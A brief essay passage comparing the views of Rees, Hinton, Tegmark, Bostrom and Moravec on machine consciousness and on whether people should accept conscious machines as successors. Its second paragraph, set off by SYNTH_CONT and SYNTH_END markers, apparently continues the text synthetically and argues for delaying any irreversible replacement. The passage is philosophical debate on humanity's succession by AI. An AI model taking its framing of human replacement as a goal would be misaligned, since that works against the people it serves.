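Proof that machines were conscious would satisfy Rees's main condition for welcoming them. It would not change Hinton's mind, because he already thinks they are conscious, or give Tegmark a reason why people should agree to be replaced. Proof that machines were not conscious would matter a great deal to Rees but much less to someone who values complexity for its own sake.

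People who would welcome conscious machines as successors still have a reason to wait, because nobody can yet tell whether a machine is conscious and the replacement might be irreversible. Bostrom calculated that we would lose very little by delaying compared with making a permanent mistake. Anyone who hopes, as Moravec did, to escape death by becoming a machine would lose more from a delay.
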